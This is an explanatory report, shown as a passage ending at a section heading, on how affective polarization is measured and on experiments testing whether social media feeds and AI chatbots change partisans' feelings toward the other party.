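# Does personalized generative content deepen affective polarization?

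## What affective polarization is and how it is measured

Affective polarization is the difference between how warmly people feel toward the political party they identify with (the in-party) and how warmly they feel toward the opposing party (the out-party). The political scientists Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes introduced the concept in 2012. Most research on it concerns Democrats and Republicans in the United States, whose dislike of each other's party has grown for more than forty years.

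Much of that research has asked whether social media feeds contribute to the dislike. Large language models (LLMs), the AI models that produce text for chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise the question again because they can write political material on request to suit one reader's loyalties. Whether such material widens the gap between the parties more than feeds of human-made posts did has to be judged largely from small shifts in survey scores. Anyone who does not know the quirks of these scores can easily mistake a small shift for a historic one.

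### Feelings, positions and beliefs about positions

Campos and Federico (2025), in *A New Measure of Affective Polarization*, start from a formal definition: people are affectively polarized when they see members of their own party in a good light and members of the other party in a bad one. The concept rests on social identity theory, a view in psychology that belonging to a group is enough to make people favour it. On this account, people can dislike the other party without having a particular disagreement with it. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* gives the example of two people who hold nearly identical positions on taxes or immigration and still describe each other as selfish or untrustworthy.

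Ideological polarization is the distance between people's positions on the issues, whatever they feel about one another. In the United States, dislike of the other party grew for close to two decades before the public's positions moved much further apart. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) tracked Americans' positions from 1988 to 2024 by sorting people into clusters based on their answers. According to the University of Cambridge, whose Political Psychology Lab ran the analysis, divisions on questions such as abortion and equality grew by 64% over the period, with almost all the growth after 2008. Levine, in *affective polarization is symmetrical*, plots how Democrats and Republicans rated each other's party and finds a fairly consistent fall from 1990 to 2016, under Clinton, Bush and Obama alike.

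*The evolving study of political polarization* (Erdogan, Jaworsky and colleagues, 2026) describes partisan sorting, in which voters bring their party into line with beliefs they already hold without becoming more extreme. Sorting can make the two parties more distinct even when the public's views don't change overall, so some of the cooling before 2008 may have been based on issues after all.

Perceived polarization is how far apart people believe the two sides' positions to be, and these beliefs are often wrong. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) asked 500 partisans six questions about buying environmentally friendly products, scored from 1 to 5. Democrats averaged 4.15 and Republicans 3.73, both favourable. But Democrats guessed, on average, that a typical Republican would be opposed. Republicans' guesses about Democrats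 were much more accurate.

Beliefs about the other side can also change without a person's own opinions changing. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 US adults discussed an issue of their choice with a chatbot that posed as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. When the chatbot's stance clashed with its supposed party, both affective and perceived polarization fell, but participants' own positions did not measurably change.

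Affective polarization is distinct from anti-democratic attitudes, such as tolerance for politicians who break democratic rules or support for political violence. Evidence that the two are linked is limited, although many scholars have assumed that people who dislike the other party more will care less about fair play. Santoro and Broockman (2022) tested the link in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* by pairing Democrats with Republicans on video calls to talk about their idea of a perfect day. Warmth toward the other party's voters rose by 9 points out of 100, but the researchers found no reliable improvement on nine outcomes related to democratic accountability, such as refusing to vote for a candidate of one's own party who violates democratic norms. Campos and Federico, reviewing other work, also report little evidence that the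 usual measure of affective polarization is linked to respect for democratic norms, though one study found a connection.

Scholars also increasingly recognize that strong attachment to a party does not always bring hostility to its rival, and *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds* (Bankert and Zingher, 2026) starts from this distinction.

### The feeling thermometer

The standard instrument is the feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks for a rating from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Its best-known home is the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of Americans around elections. As Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) quotes the question, ratings above 50 mean that respondents feel favourable and warm toward a group, ratings below 50 mean that they do not care much for it, and 50 is for people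 who feel neither way. Researchers then subtract:

affective polarization = in-party rating − out-party rating

Campos and Federico call the result "warmth bias". It is appealing largely because it needs only two questions, both of which have been on surveys for decades.

If a voter rates her own party 70 and the other party 20, her score is the difference, 50. If she warms to the other party and rates it 30, her score drops to 40. It also drops to 40 if she becomes disillusioned with her own party and rates it 60, while feeling as cold toward the other side as before. The score alone doesn't show which change occurred. A voter who rates both parties 80 also gets the same score, zero, as one who rates both 20.

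Affective polarization can fall because people like their own party less or because they like the other party more, and an experiment by Kim and colleagues found both. People who talked with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them ended up 3.12 points less polarized than people whose own-party chatbot agreed. Most of that difference, 2.28 points, came from liking their own party less. A chatbot from the other party that agreed with them produced a fall of 5.29 points, of which 4.27 came from greater warmth toward the out-party. Only the out-party change counts toward reducing hostility, so it helps to check which rating moved when a study reports a drop in affective polarization.

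Some researchers avoid the problem by asking only about the out-party. This measures hostility more cleanly, but it leaves out in-party warmth, the other half of the formula. A change in the out-party rating equals a change in the full score only if in-party warmth stays the same.

### Faults of the thermometer

A respondent who rates "the Republican Party" at 15 may be thinking of Republican neighbours or of Republican senators. Druckman and Levendusky examined this ambiguity in *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Partisanship*. According to Campos and Federico, some respondents in their experiment rated the opposing party, some its politicians and some its voters, and they were warmer toward the voters than toward the party or its politicians. The usual scores may therefore exaggerate how much ordinary Democrats and Republicans dislike one another. Erdogan and colleagues call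 hostility between citizens horizontal polarization and hostility toward parties and leaders vertical polarization.

The question's wording may lead respondents to think of politicians. The political scientist Fiorina, in *What About Affective Polarization*, quotes a version that opens with "some of our political leaders and other people who are in the news". Until 1982 ANES asked about "Democrats" and "Republicans", and since then it has asked about the parties, so the oldest and newest ratings do not measure quite the same thing.

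Rating a party at zero has no consequences for the respondent, and some people may do it out of loyalty. Erdogan and colleagues use the term expressive responding for exaggerating a disagreement to signal which side one is on. Respondents may also understate their dislike. Good Authority notes that people who fill in the ANES questionnaire by themselves rate the out-party roughly 6 to 8 points lower than people who talk to an interviewer, and attributes this gap to respondents softening negative views in front of a stranger. It also warns against interpreting low ratings as hatred, since the question asks only about favourable and unfavourable feelings.

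In countries with many parties, there is no single out-party whose rating can be subtracted from a voter's rating of her own party. According to Campos and Federico, researchers usually subtract the average rating of all other parties, or of the parties outside the voter's own electoral bloc, or they compare whole ideological blocs. The choice can change the score considerably. If a voter rates her own party 80, its coalition ally 60, and two rivals 20 and 10, her score is 50 against all three other parties, whose average is 30, and 65 against the two rivals alone. Scales also differ. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* converts every rating to a 0–10 scale, on which a change of 2 points equals 20 points on the American thermometer.

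### Other measures

Besides using the feeling thermometer, researchers ask respondents whether words such as "honest", "selfish" or "hypocritical" describe the members of each party, or how much they trust each party. Social distance questions ask about personal ties, such as how a respondent would feel if a son or daughter married someone from the other party. In YouGov polls, majorities of both Democrats and Republicans say they would be unhappy. Druckman and Levendusky found that most of these questions measure the same underlying attitude as the thermometer but that social distance questions do not, so a person can be cold toward the Democratic Party and still be content with a Democratic son-in-law.

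Campos and Federico think a single number is not enough to measure affective polarization. Their nine-question scale separates othering (believing that the parties' members are fundamentally different kinds of people), aversion (disliking and avoiding the other side) and moralization (seeing one's own partisanship as an expression of basic values). Unlike the thermometer gap in most earlier studies, scores on the full scale correlate with support for anti-democratic actions by politicians and for political violence. These correlations don't show whether lowering someone's score would change their view of violence.

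Behaviour with money at stake is the best check on whether people mean what they tell a pollster. In *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA*, Fetchenhauer, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) designed a "nastiness game" and ran it around the 2024 presidential election. One player can pass $2.50 to a second player, who keeps it either way and decides only whether the first player receives $3.75 or nothing. The share of second players who left the first player with nothing was 8.1% when the two supported the same party and 34.0% when they supported opposing parties. Many of those who did this to an opponent thought it was the right thing to do. Only one participant in ten received real money for a decision, but feeling-thermometer answers have no money at stake, and the result suggests that people mean the coldness they report in surveys.

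The same researchers then tried an intervention that had reduced partisan animosity in earlier work. It made participants like their opponents more but did not reduce discrimination against them.

### The American trend

In the University of Arizona's chart of ANES data, the average in-party rating was 70.7 in 1978 and 70.1 in 2024, while the average out-party rating fell from 48.0 to 20.6. The gap between them grew from 22.7 to 49.5 points, mostly because out-party ratings fell. Extreme answers have changed most. Tyler and Iyengar (2023) report in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization* that the share of partisans rating the other party at zero rose from 8% in 2000 to 40% in 2020.

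Part of the rise is an artefact, and Tyler and Iyengar measured how much. ANES may attract too many strong partisans, so they reweighted its sample to match the General Social Survey, a broader survey with far less political content. The gap's growth from 1978 to 2020 shrank only from 30.9 to 29.3 points. ANES also asks dozens of political questions before the thermometer, which could make respondents answer in a more partisan way. To test this, they gave 500 people a questionnaire about politics and 500 others one about consumer products. The group asked about politics was no more polarized.

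The measured gap depends on how people take the survey. ANES added online questionnaires in 2012, and in the years when it used both methods, the gap was 8 to 9 points wider online than face to face. Tyler and Iyengar estimate that with face-to-face interviews throughout, the rise from 1980 to 2020 would have been 18.9 points instead of 27.1. About 30% of the apparent increase therefore comes from the switch in method, and the rest is a real increase.

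In Good Authority's figures, which use only answers given to interviewers, the out-party rating also fell, from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. The University of Arizona's figure for 2024 is 20.6, which appears to include the lower ratings people give online.

### What a few points amount to

Experiments on political content usually shift thermometer ratings by a few points. Since that means little to most readers, researchers often divide the shift by the yearly pace of the national trend and report it in years. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered people's feeds on X for a week. A less hostile feed raised warmth toward the out-party by 2.11 points, which they equated with three years of change. Lira Luttges and colleagues equated a 4.3-point gain after a ten-minute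 chatbot conversation with eight years, and Santoro and Broockman described their 9-point change as more than two decades.

Dividing the points by the years shows that each team assumed a different annual rate. A change of 2.11 points in three years is 0.70 points a year, 4.3 points in eight years is 0.54, and 9 points in 20 years is 0.45. The table converts all of the results at two common rates. The first is 0.60 points a year, from the fall of 27.4 points in 46 years that the University of Arizona reported. The second is 0.48, from Good Authority's interviewer-only fall of 22 points over the same period.

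| Study | Change in out-party warmth | Years the researchers gave | Years at 0.60 a year | Years at 0.48 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, less hostile feed | +2.11 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| Piccardi and colleagues, more hostile feed | −2.48 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | +4.3 | 8 | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Santoro and Broockman | +9 | over 20 | 15.1 | 18.8 |

These conversions are all valid, but "three years" and "eight years" are not directly comparable because they were converted differently. The pace of change also varied. Tyler and Iyengar followed 1,747 partisans who answered online in both 2016 and 2020, and the gap between their two ratings widened by 9.0 points in four years. At that rate, a change of 2.11 points takes about eleven months.

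A one-week shift is also not equivalent to a piece of the trend, because the trend is a lasting decline and most experimental shifts disappear. Piccardi and colleagues measured theirs the day after the experiment ended and did not test whether it lasted. In the chatbot study by Lira Luttges and colleagues, most of the warmth had faded within a week, and Santoro and Broockman found no remaining effect in their study at three months. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025), a meta-analysis of 77 treatments meant to reduce partisan animosity, puts the average effect at 5.4 points, with decay within two weeks. At the US trend of 0.60 points a year, that effect would reverse nine years of change, but only temporarily.

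The samples and the groups being rated also differ. ANES aims to represent the whole country, while Piccardi and colleagues studied X users who installed a browser extension and whose feeds were at least 5% political. Piccardi and colleagues asked about people in the opposing party, and Santoro and Broockman asked about its voters. The modern trend line is based on ratings of the party itself, which respondents rate more coldly.

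A small effect can still matter. Piccardi and colleagues point out that a platform using their ranking would apply it continuously. Over years of daily exposure, the effect might add up or level off. *Why Depolarization is Hard* reports that repeated doses of conciliatory treatments did not produce substantially larger or longer-lasting gains, but this does not show what repeated doses of hostile content do.

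Researchers also report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation. It is meant to make studies comparable, but sometimes it doesn't. In their chatbot study, Lira Luttges and colleagues report d = 0.37 for a 4.3-point change, while Santoro and Broockman report d = 0.34 for a 9-point change. This is probably because the chatbot study compared each person before and after, and divided by the standard deviation of those individual changes, which is small. In another experiment by the chatbot researchers, out-party ratings had a standard deviation of about 20 points. Dividing by that instead gives a d of roughly 0.2 for 4.3 points and about 0.1 for 2.11 points.

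Studies of persuasion mostly measure effects in percentage points (pp), where 1 pp is one point on a 0–100 scale of agreement with a claim or policy. A message that moves people 3 pp toward supporting a tax cut may not change how they feel about the party that opposes it.

### Curated, generated and personalized content

Curated content is material that people or organizations make and that an algorithm selects or ranks for a user. The main feed on X is an example. Content is still curated when AI does the ranking. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, an LLM scored posts for hostility and the researchers' software moved them up or down, but the posts came from X.

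Generated content is text, images, audio or video that an AI model makes, often in answer to one user's request. A model can write a new hostile post whenever someone asks, so the supply is less limited than it was for Piccardi and colleagues. To make feeds more hostile, they could only add hostile posts from other participants' feeds, and they managed to add about 11 a day per person.

Personalization means fitting content to a user based on traits the user has stated, conversations the system has stored, or views the system has inferred. It is distinct from generation, since a feed can be highly personalized without containing any generated text. The chatbot in the study by Lira Luttges and colleagues generated every word but was instructed only to answer as a typical member of the other party, so its replies were only slightly personalized. Kim and colleagues personalized their chatbot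 more by giving it the participant's own written opinion to respond to. An experiment that compares a personalized chatbot with an ordinary feed changes both personalization and generation, so any difference it finds could come from either.

Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with and validate its user, is narrower than personalization. A chatbot can use what a person has told it to find the counter-argument most likely to change their mind, which is personalized but the opposite of sycophantic.

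### The argument in five premises

The case that personalized generated content deepens affective polarization, and does so more than feeds did, needs all of the following to be true:

1. The content people see changes how they feel about the other party.
2. AI fits content to the person, and the fit makes the content stronger.
3. AI systems do in fact fit political content to their users.
4. Content fitted in this way raises hostility toward the out-party.
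5. People will take in a great deal of it, in place of something less hostile.

Evidence for one premise is often mistaken for evidence for another. A finding that tailored messages persuade better than generic ones supports premise 2, but the gain is usually in agreement with a policy, which is a different outcome from hostility. Showing that a chatbot can write furious partisan copy when instructed to doesn't establish premise 3, which is about whether chatbots lean that way when an ordinary user asks about immigration. In experiments by Kim and by Lira Luttges, chatbots generated political content, some of it fitted closely to the person, that made people warmer toward the other side. Knowing that content is generated and personalized is therefore not enough to predict the direction of its effect, so premise 4 needs evidence about the kind of content people actually get.

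How much any of this matters for a country depends on Premise 5. Suppose that one adult in ten regularly reads hostile AI content, and that each of them becomes 2.48 points colder toward the out-party, the effect that the more hostile X feed had on its readers. Average warmth toward the out-party nationwide would then fall by about a quarter of a point, equal to five months of the long-run decline. It would not fall at all if those readers would otherwise have spent the time on equally hostile posts written by people.

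## Did social media feeds make partisans more hostile?

Premise 1, that what people see changes how they feel about the other party, is easiest to test on feeds of human-made posts. Researchers have run experiments on such feeds with tens of thousands of people, and AI content would be worse only if its effects were larger than the ones they found. The findings seem to conflict at first. Moving hostile posts up or down on X changed partisans' feelings about the other party within a week, but much larger experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, found no change.

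### Moving hostile posts on X

The most direct test is the X experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, because it changed the amount of hostile political content and little else. The team recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, a stretch of the presidential campaign that Beckwith calls volatile in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted X's algorithmically ranked "For You" feed before it reached the screen. An LLM identified the political posts and checked each for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Before the team altered the feeds, about one in ten of the posts that participants viewed met this standard.

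The extension left every feed unchanged for three days, then altered the feeds of randomly chosen participants for the next seven. In a group of 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the treated participants' feeds, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91%. In a parallel group of 529, it added hostile posts that agreed with the treated participants' own politics, which raised exposure by 23%. The rest of each group kept their usual ranking. Every feed loaded with the same delay of about three seconds, so participants could not detect the treatment from a slower page, and 74% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their use of X.

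The resulting shifts in warmth toward the other party's supporters were 2.11 points up and 2.48 down relative to the control groups, but both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points for the rise and from −0.17 to −4.79 for the fall, so the true effects could be negligible or about twice the estimates. Short surveys that people answered while scrolling the feed showed shifts of 3.24 points up and 2.56 down. The team found no reliable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

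Removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts reduced partisan hostility about as much as adding a quarter more increased it, which might mean that adding a hostile post has a larger effect than removing one. The confidence intervals are too wide to tell, but the possibility matters for AI content because people might read it on top of what they already see.

The number of hostile posts also affected people's emotions while they used the feed. On a 0–100 scale, those shown fewer hostile posts reported 5.05 points less anger and 3.68 points less sadness, and those shown more reported 5.13 points more anger and 4.38 points more sadness. Calm and excitement did not change. In the survey after the experiment, the differences in emotion were no longer significant.

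Engagement did not clearly change. People who saw more hostile posts favourited 5.46% of the posts they viewed, compared with 4.48% in their control group. People who saw fewer favourited 4.15%, compared with 4.96% in theirs. Reposts showed the same pattern, but none of these differences, nor those in time spent on X, was statistically significant. A platform that showed fewer hostile posts might lose little activity, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest loss.

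It is unclear how long the warmth lasts, and the sample limits how well the result generalizes to the public. The study required at least 5% political content, which excluded about a quarter of the people screened, and the extension altered X only in desktop browsers.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Around the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on a series of experiments with consenting users. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), Meta said it could not tamper with the findings, but it helped shape the questions and methods. Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project, judged the studies rigorous but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

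Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, replaced the ranked feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The study ran from October to December with 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). Users without the algorithm spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw almost half as much uncivil content, according to Iyer, and more posts from moderate friends, but also more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The new feed had no significant effect on affective polarization over the three months.

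Other teams removed particular kinds of content. One took most reshared posts out of participants' Facebook feeds for three months. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* reports that these users saw substantially less political news and knew less about the news, with no significant effect on polarization. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads for six weeks for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users had no detectable effect on polarization, perhaps because most presidential ads were aimed at the parties' own supporters.

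In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the idea that social media feeds are echo chambers, where people hear mostly from their own side. They first measured what US adults saw on Facebook. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 14.7% from those on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Explicitly political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw.

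The researchers then enrolled 23,377 users and, for a random half, demoted everything from like-minded sources from late September to late December. The like-minded share of the feed fell from 53.7% to 36.2%. Neutral sources filled more of the space than opposing ones did, and treated users became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that still reached them. Affective polarization did not change, and neither did the seven other attitudes in the main analysis. None of the 272 subgroup estimates was significant after correction for multiple tests. The study could have detected a change in affective polarization of 0.019 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect that Piccardi's team found on X.

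### Leaving the platform altogether

Quitting a platform is a stronger treatment than any change to how its feed is ranked. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow recruited 2,743 Facebook users and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Other researchers often cite the result as a reduction in political polarization, including Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Deactivation mainly narrowed the gap between people's views on policy. Dislike of the other party also fell, but the change was not statistically significant.

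Allcott and Gentzkow led a much larger version in 2020. According to Iyer, the study covered 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and a random subset deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the election. The effects on affective polarization were close to zero on both platforms. Deactivating Facebook may have lowered votes for Donald Trump, but Gauthier and colleagues point out that this effect missed the significance threshold Allcott and Gentzkow's team had set in advance.

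If quitting Facebook for six weeks does not make people warmer toward the other party, changing how it ranks posts is unlikely to do so in the same time. The deactivation studies are weaker evidence about long-run effects, because people who quit for a few weeks keep the opinions they formed over years of use, and they still talk to friends and follow news that social media may have influenced.

### What the platforms' own ranking promotes

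Platforms rank posts largely by predicting what each user will click on, like, reply to or linger over. Researchers can audit a feed to find out whether this favours hostile posts, by comparing what the algorithm selects with what a simpler rule would have shown.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the algorithmic and chronological feeds on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed, then had the user rate all of them in random order. The algorithm's tweets contained more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side and 0.08 better about their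 own. Users' choices of whom to follow do not explain the extra hostility, because the chronological feed contained only accounts they followed.

Milli and colleagues found that users valued the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. When the researchers built a third feed from the tweets each user said they wanted, tweets attacking the user's own side became rarer, but the share attacking the other side stayed about the same.

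Replies may explain why an algorithm would promote posts its users dislike. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, collected the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 and used an LLM to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others. The accounts people followed broadly matched the values they said they held, but the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to conflict with those values, more strongly for Democrats than for Republicans. People sometimes reply to a post because they object to it, and X's ranking gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers have not yet tested this explanation experimentally. Piccardi's data also complicate it, since political posts drew more engagement than other posts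 but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones.

TikTok's algorithm decides more of what people watch because users have less control over what comes next. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used automated accounts with simulated locations in New York, Texas and Georgia from the end of April to November 2024. Each partisan account watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The accounts watched about 394,000 videos over 323 usable runs. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more recommendations from the opposing party than Republican accounts did. Most of the difference came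 from videos attacking a party rather than praising one. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of those recommended. The audit shows that TikTok recommended partisan attacks unevenly, but because the accounts were automated, it could not measure how those videos affected viewers' feelings.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. The algorithmic feed showed 27% more posts from political activists than the chronological feed and 58% fewer from news organizations. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, and their opinions moved to the right. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Trump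 unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively. The effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization was −0.004 standard deviations, effectively zero.

Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed changed neither opinions nor affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues explain the result for opinions by noting that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. They suggest that something similar explains why the chronological feed had no political effect on Facebook and Instagram. This explanation does not support the idea that X's algorithm had raised hostility earlier and that the effect persisted, because hostility did not rise among people who switched the algorithm on. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in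 the USA* offers a different reason, that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows.

The audit by Milli's team and this experiment together show that people's immediate reactions to a feed may predict little about how they feel later. In the audit, Twitter's algorithm picked tweets that made people feel worse about their political opponents when they read them. In the experiment, on the same platform a few months later, people who had used the algorithm for seven weeks felt no worse about their opponents than people without it.

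### Six months of friendlier ranking

Every treatment so far lasted three months or less. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran theirs from September 2024 to February 2025 on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Their sample of 9,386 people installed an extension like the one Piccardi's team had used. About 2,700 kept the usual ranking, and the rest each got one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers:

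- moving up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning
- doing the same while moving down insults and moral outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that an LLM predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value
- replacing political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of the two parties
- adding news, matched to the user's interests, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics

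Across all five rankings, the gap between in-party and out-party ratings shrank by 1.5 points. The main index, which also included comfort with having friends from the other party, fell by 0.027 standard deviations. All five estimates pointed toward less polarization, but only two were significant on their own, those for the ranking that also demoted insults and outrage (0.042) and the one that added news (0.044). Neither support for partisan violence nor empathy with the other side changed measurably. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and about 19 seconds a day more on X, and they rated their experience a little worse.

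Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 points as similar to the 2.11 points on X, but the numbers measure different things. The 1.5 points is a change in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and their warmth toward the other. Part of that change came from people cooling toward their own party, so warmth toward the other side must have risen by less than 1.5 points.

### Why the results differ

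The table sets out the experiments that reported on affective polarization.

| Experiment | People in the study | Length of treatment | What changed | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 | 7 days | Hostile posts moved down on X | Out-party warmth +2.11 points |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 | 7 days | Hostile posts added on X | Out-party warmth −2.48 points |
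| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Friendlier ranking on three platforms | Gap −1.5 points |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Algorithmic or chronological feed on X | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | 3 months | Fewer like-minded sources on Facebook | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | About 44,000 | 3 months | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | None detected |
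| Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues | 35,442 | 6 weeks | Accounts deactivated on Facebook or Instagram | Close to zero |

The experiments that found an effect selected posts by their content. Those that found none mostly changed the sources or order of posts, which can leave most of the hostility in place. When Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded sources, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw, or about one fewer a day. The chronological feed removed almost half of Facebook's uncivil content, but at that starting level this would have been only one or two posts in every hundred. Piccardi's team started with a feed in which more than ten posts in every hundred were hostile, and removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts. The comparison is rough because "uncivil" and "hostile" are labels from different classifiers, but the gap between removing one or two posts in every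 hundred and removing nearly ten is large.

Platforms and audiences also differ. About a third of what Piccardi's participants viewed concerned politics, against 6.9% for the median Facebook user. A large change to a Facebook feed may therefore barely change the political material a person sees in a day, which also comes from television, friends and other websites. The same kind of change affects more political material when the feed is heavily political. Allen and Tucker, as quoted by Beckwith, add in their comment on the X experiment that "what was true of Twitter 4 years ago" might not hold for X today.

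Showing people more of the other side does not reliably reduce hostility either. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment by Levy, who asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing side and found that polarization fell by 0.96 points. Piccardi and colleagues cite both that study and another field experiment in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization. These results fit the idea that what opponents write matters more than how often people hear from them.

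Some of the null results may also reflect the direction in which researchers changed the feeds. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues only reduced exposure to like-minded sources, and they warn that increasing it might polarize people more than reducing it calms them. Users had also spent years on these platforms before the experiments, and a few months of change may be too little to undo the effects of that use. In the six-month experiment, people were still slightly less polarized while the treatment continued, which is some evidence against the worry that effects vanish as people get used to a new feed. Nobody has shown whether they stayed that way afterwards.

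All of these experiments changed only the participants' feeds. People on a chronological feed still read posts by friends whose feeds the algorithm ranked. Politicians and journalists kept writing for the usual ranking, because a few thousand altered feeds gave them no reason to stop. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect for these reasons, and because their extension could not reach phones, where most people use social media. This is plausible, but an experiment that assigns individuals at random cannot measure the effect of a platform-wide change.

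A fair baseline for feeds is therefore that changing the content itself shifts hostility by one to two points on a 100-point scale, while changing only the content's source or order has no detectable effect. Premise 1 holds in this modest form. The evidence that the platforms' ordinary ranking made people more hostile is weaker, because the one experiment that switched X's algorithm on found no such effect within seven weeks.

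### The historical objection

Long-term trends give reason to doubt that feeds have much effect on polarization across a whole country. The economists Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro reported in 2017 that political polarization in the United States had grown most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. It rose more among older Americans than among those aged 18 to 39, the opposite of what one would expect if online content were the main cause. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), they compared twelve wealthy democracies over four decades. Affective polarization rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries and fell in six, although social media spread through all of them.

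The timing supports the same conclusion. In Good Authority's interviewer-only figures, Americans have cooled toward the other party by 22 points since 1978. Seventeen of those points came by 2016, the year Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm, and many came before Facebook existed. The yearly pace rose from 0.45 points before 2016 to 0.63 after, so feeds could have contributed recently. But the comparison rests on three survey years, and much else happened in American politics after 2016.

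The experiments imply a small national effect. Nyhan and colleagues put Twitter's reach at 23% of the American public. If all those users reacted as Piccardi's participants did, removing nearly all hostile posts would warm the average American toward the other party by about half a point (2.11 × 0.23), or roughly 2% of the decline in warmth since 1978.

Most of this evidence is compatible with social media making partisans more hostile. The comparison of age groups shows that something besides the internet, such as partisan television, polarized older Americans, but feeds could still have a smaller effect on the people who use them. The comparison of countries shows that social media is not enough to polarize a country by itself, but it may do so where parties are already hostile and plenty of people post attacks, as in the United States. Stray and colleagues cite the same cross-country work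 to claim that polarization is rising in other countries too, which is true of five of the eleven.

Feeds could also affect people who never open them. If ranking rewards politicians and journalists for attacking opponents, the attacks also appear in speeches and on television, where older people see them. Comparing heavy internet users with light ones would then understate the effect, because both groups would be exposed to the same harsher rhetoric. Experiments on individual feeds cannot confirm or rule this out, because the treatment and control groups watch the same politicians.

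## Does fitting a message to the person make it stronger?

Changing what a feed shows can shift people's warmth toward the other party by a point or two. AI content could do more if a message written for one reader affects her more than a message written for everyone, as premise 2 claims. Political campaigns have long assumed this and practiced microtargeting, which means choosing or writing messages according to what they know about each voter. LLMs make this easier because they can write a new argument for each voter in seconds. Most tests of microtargeting have measured whether people came to agree with a policy or prefer a candidate, not how they felt about a party.

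### The largest test of tailoring

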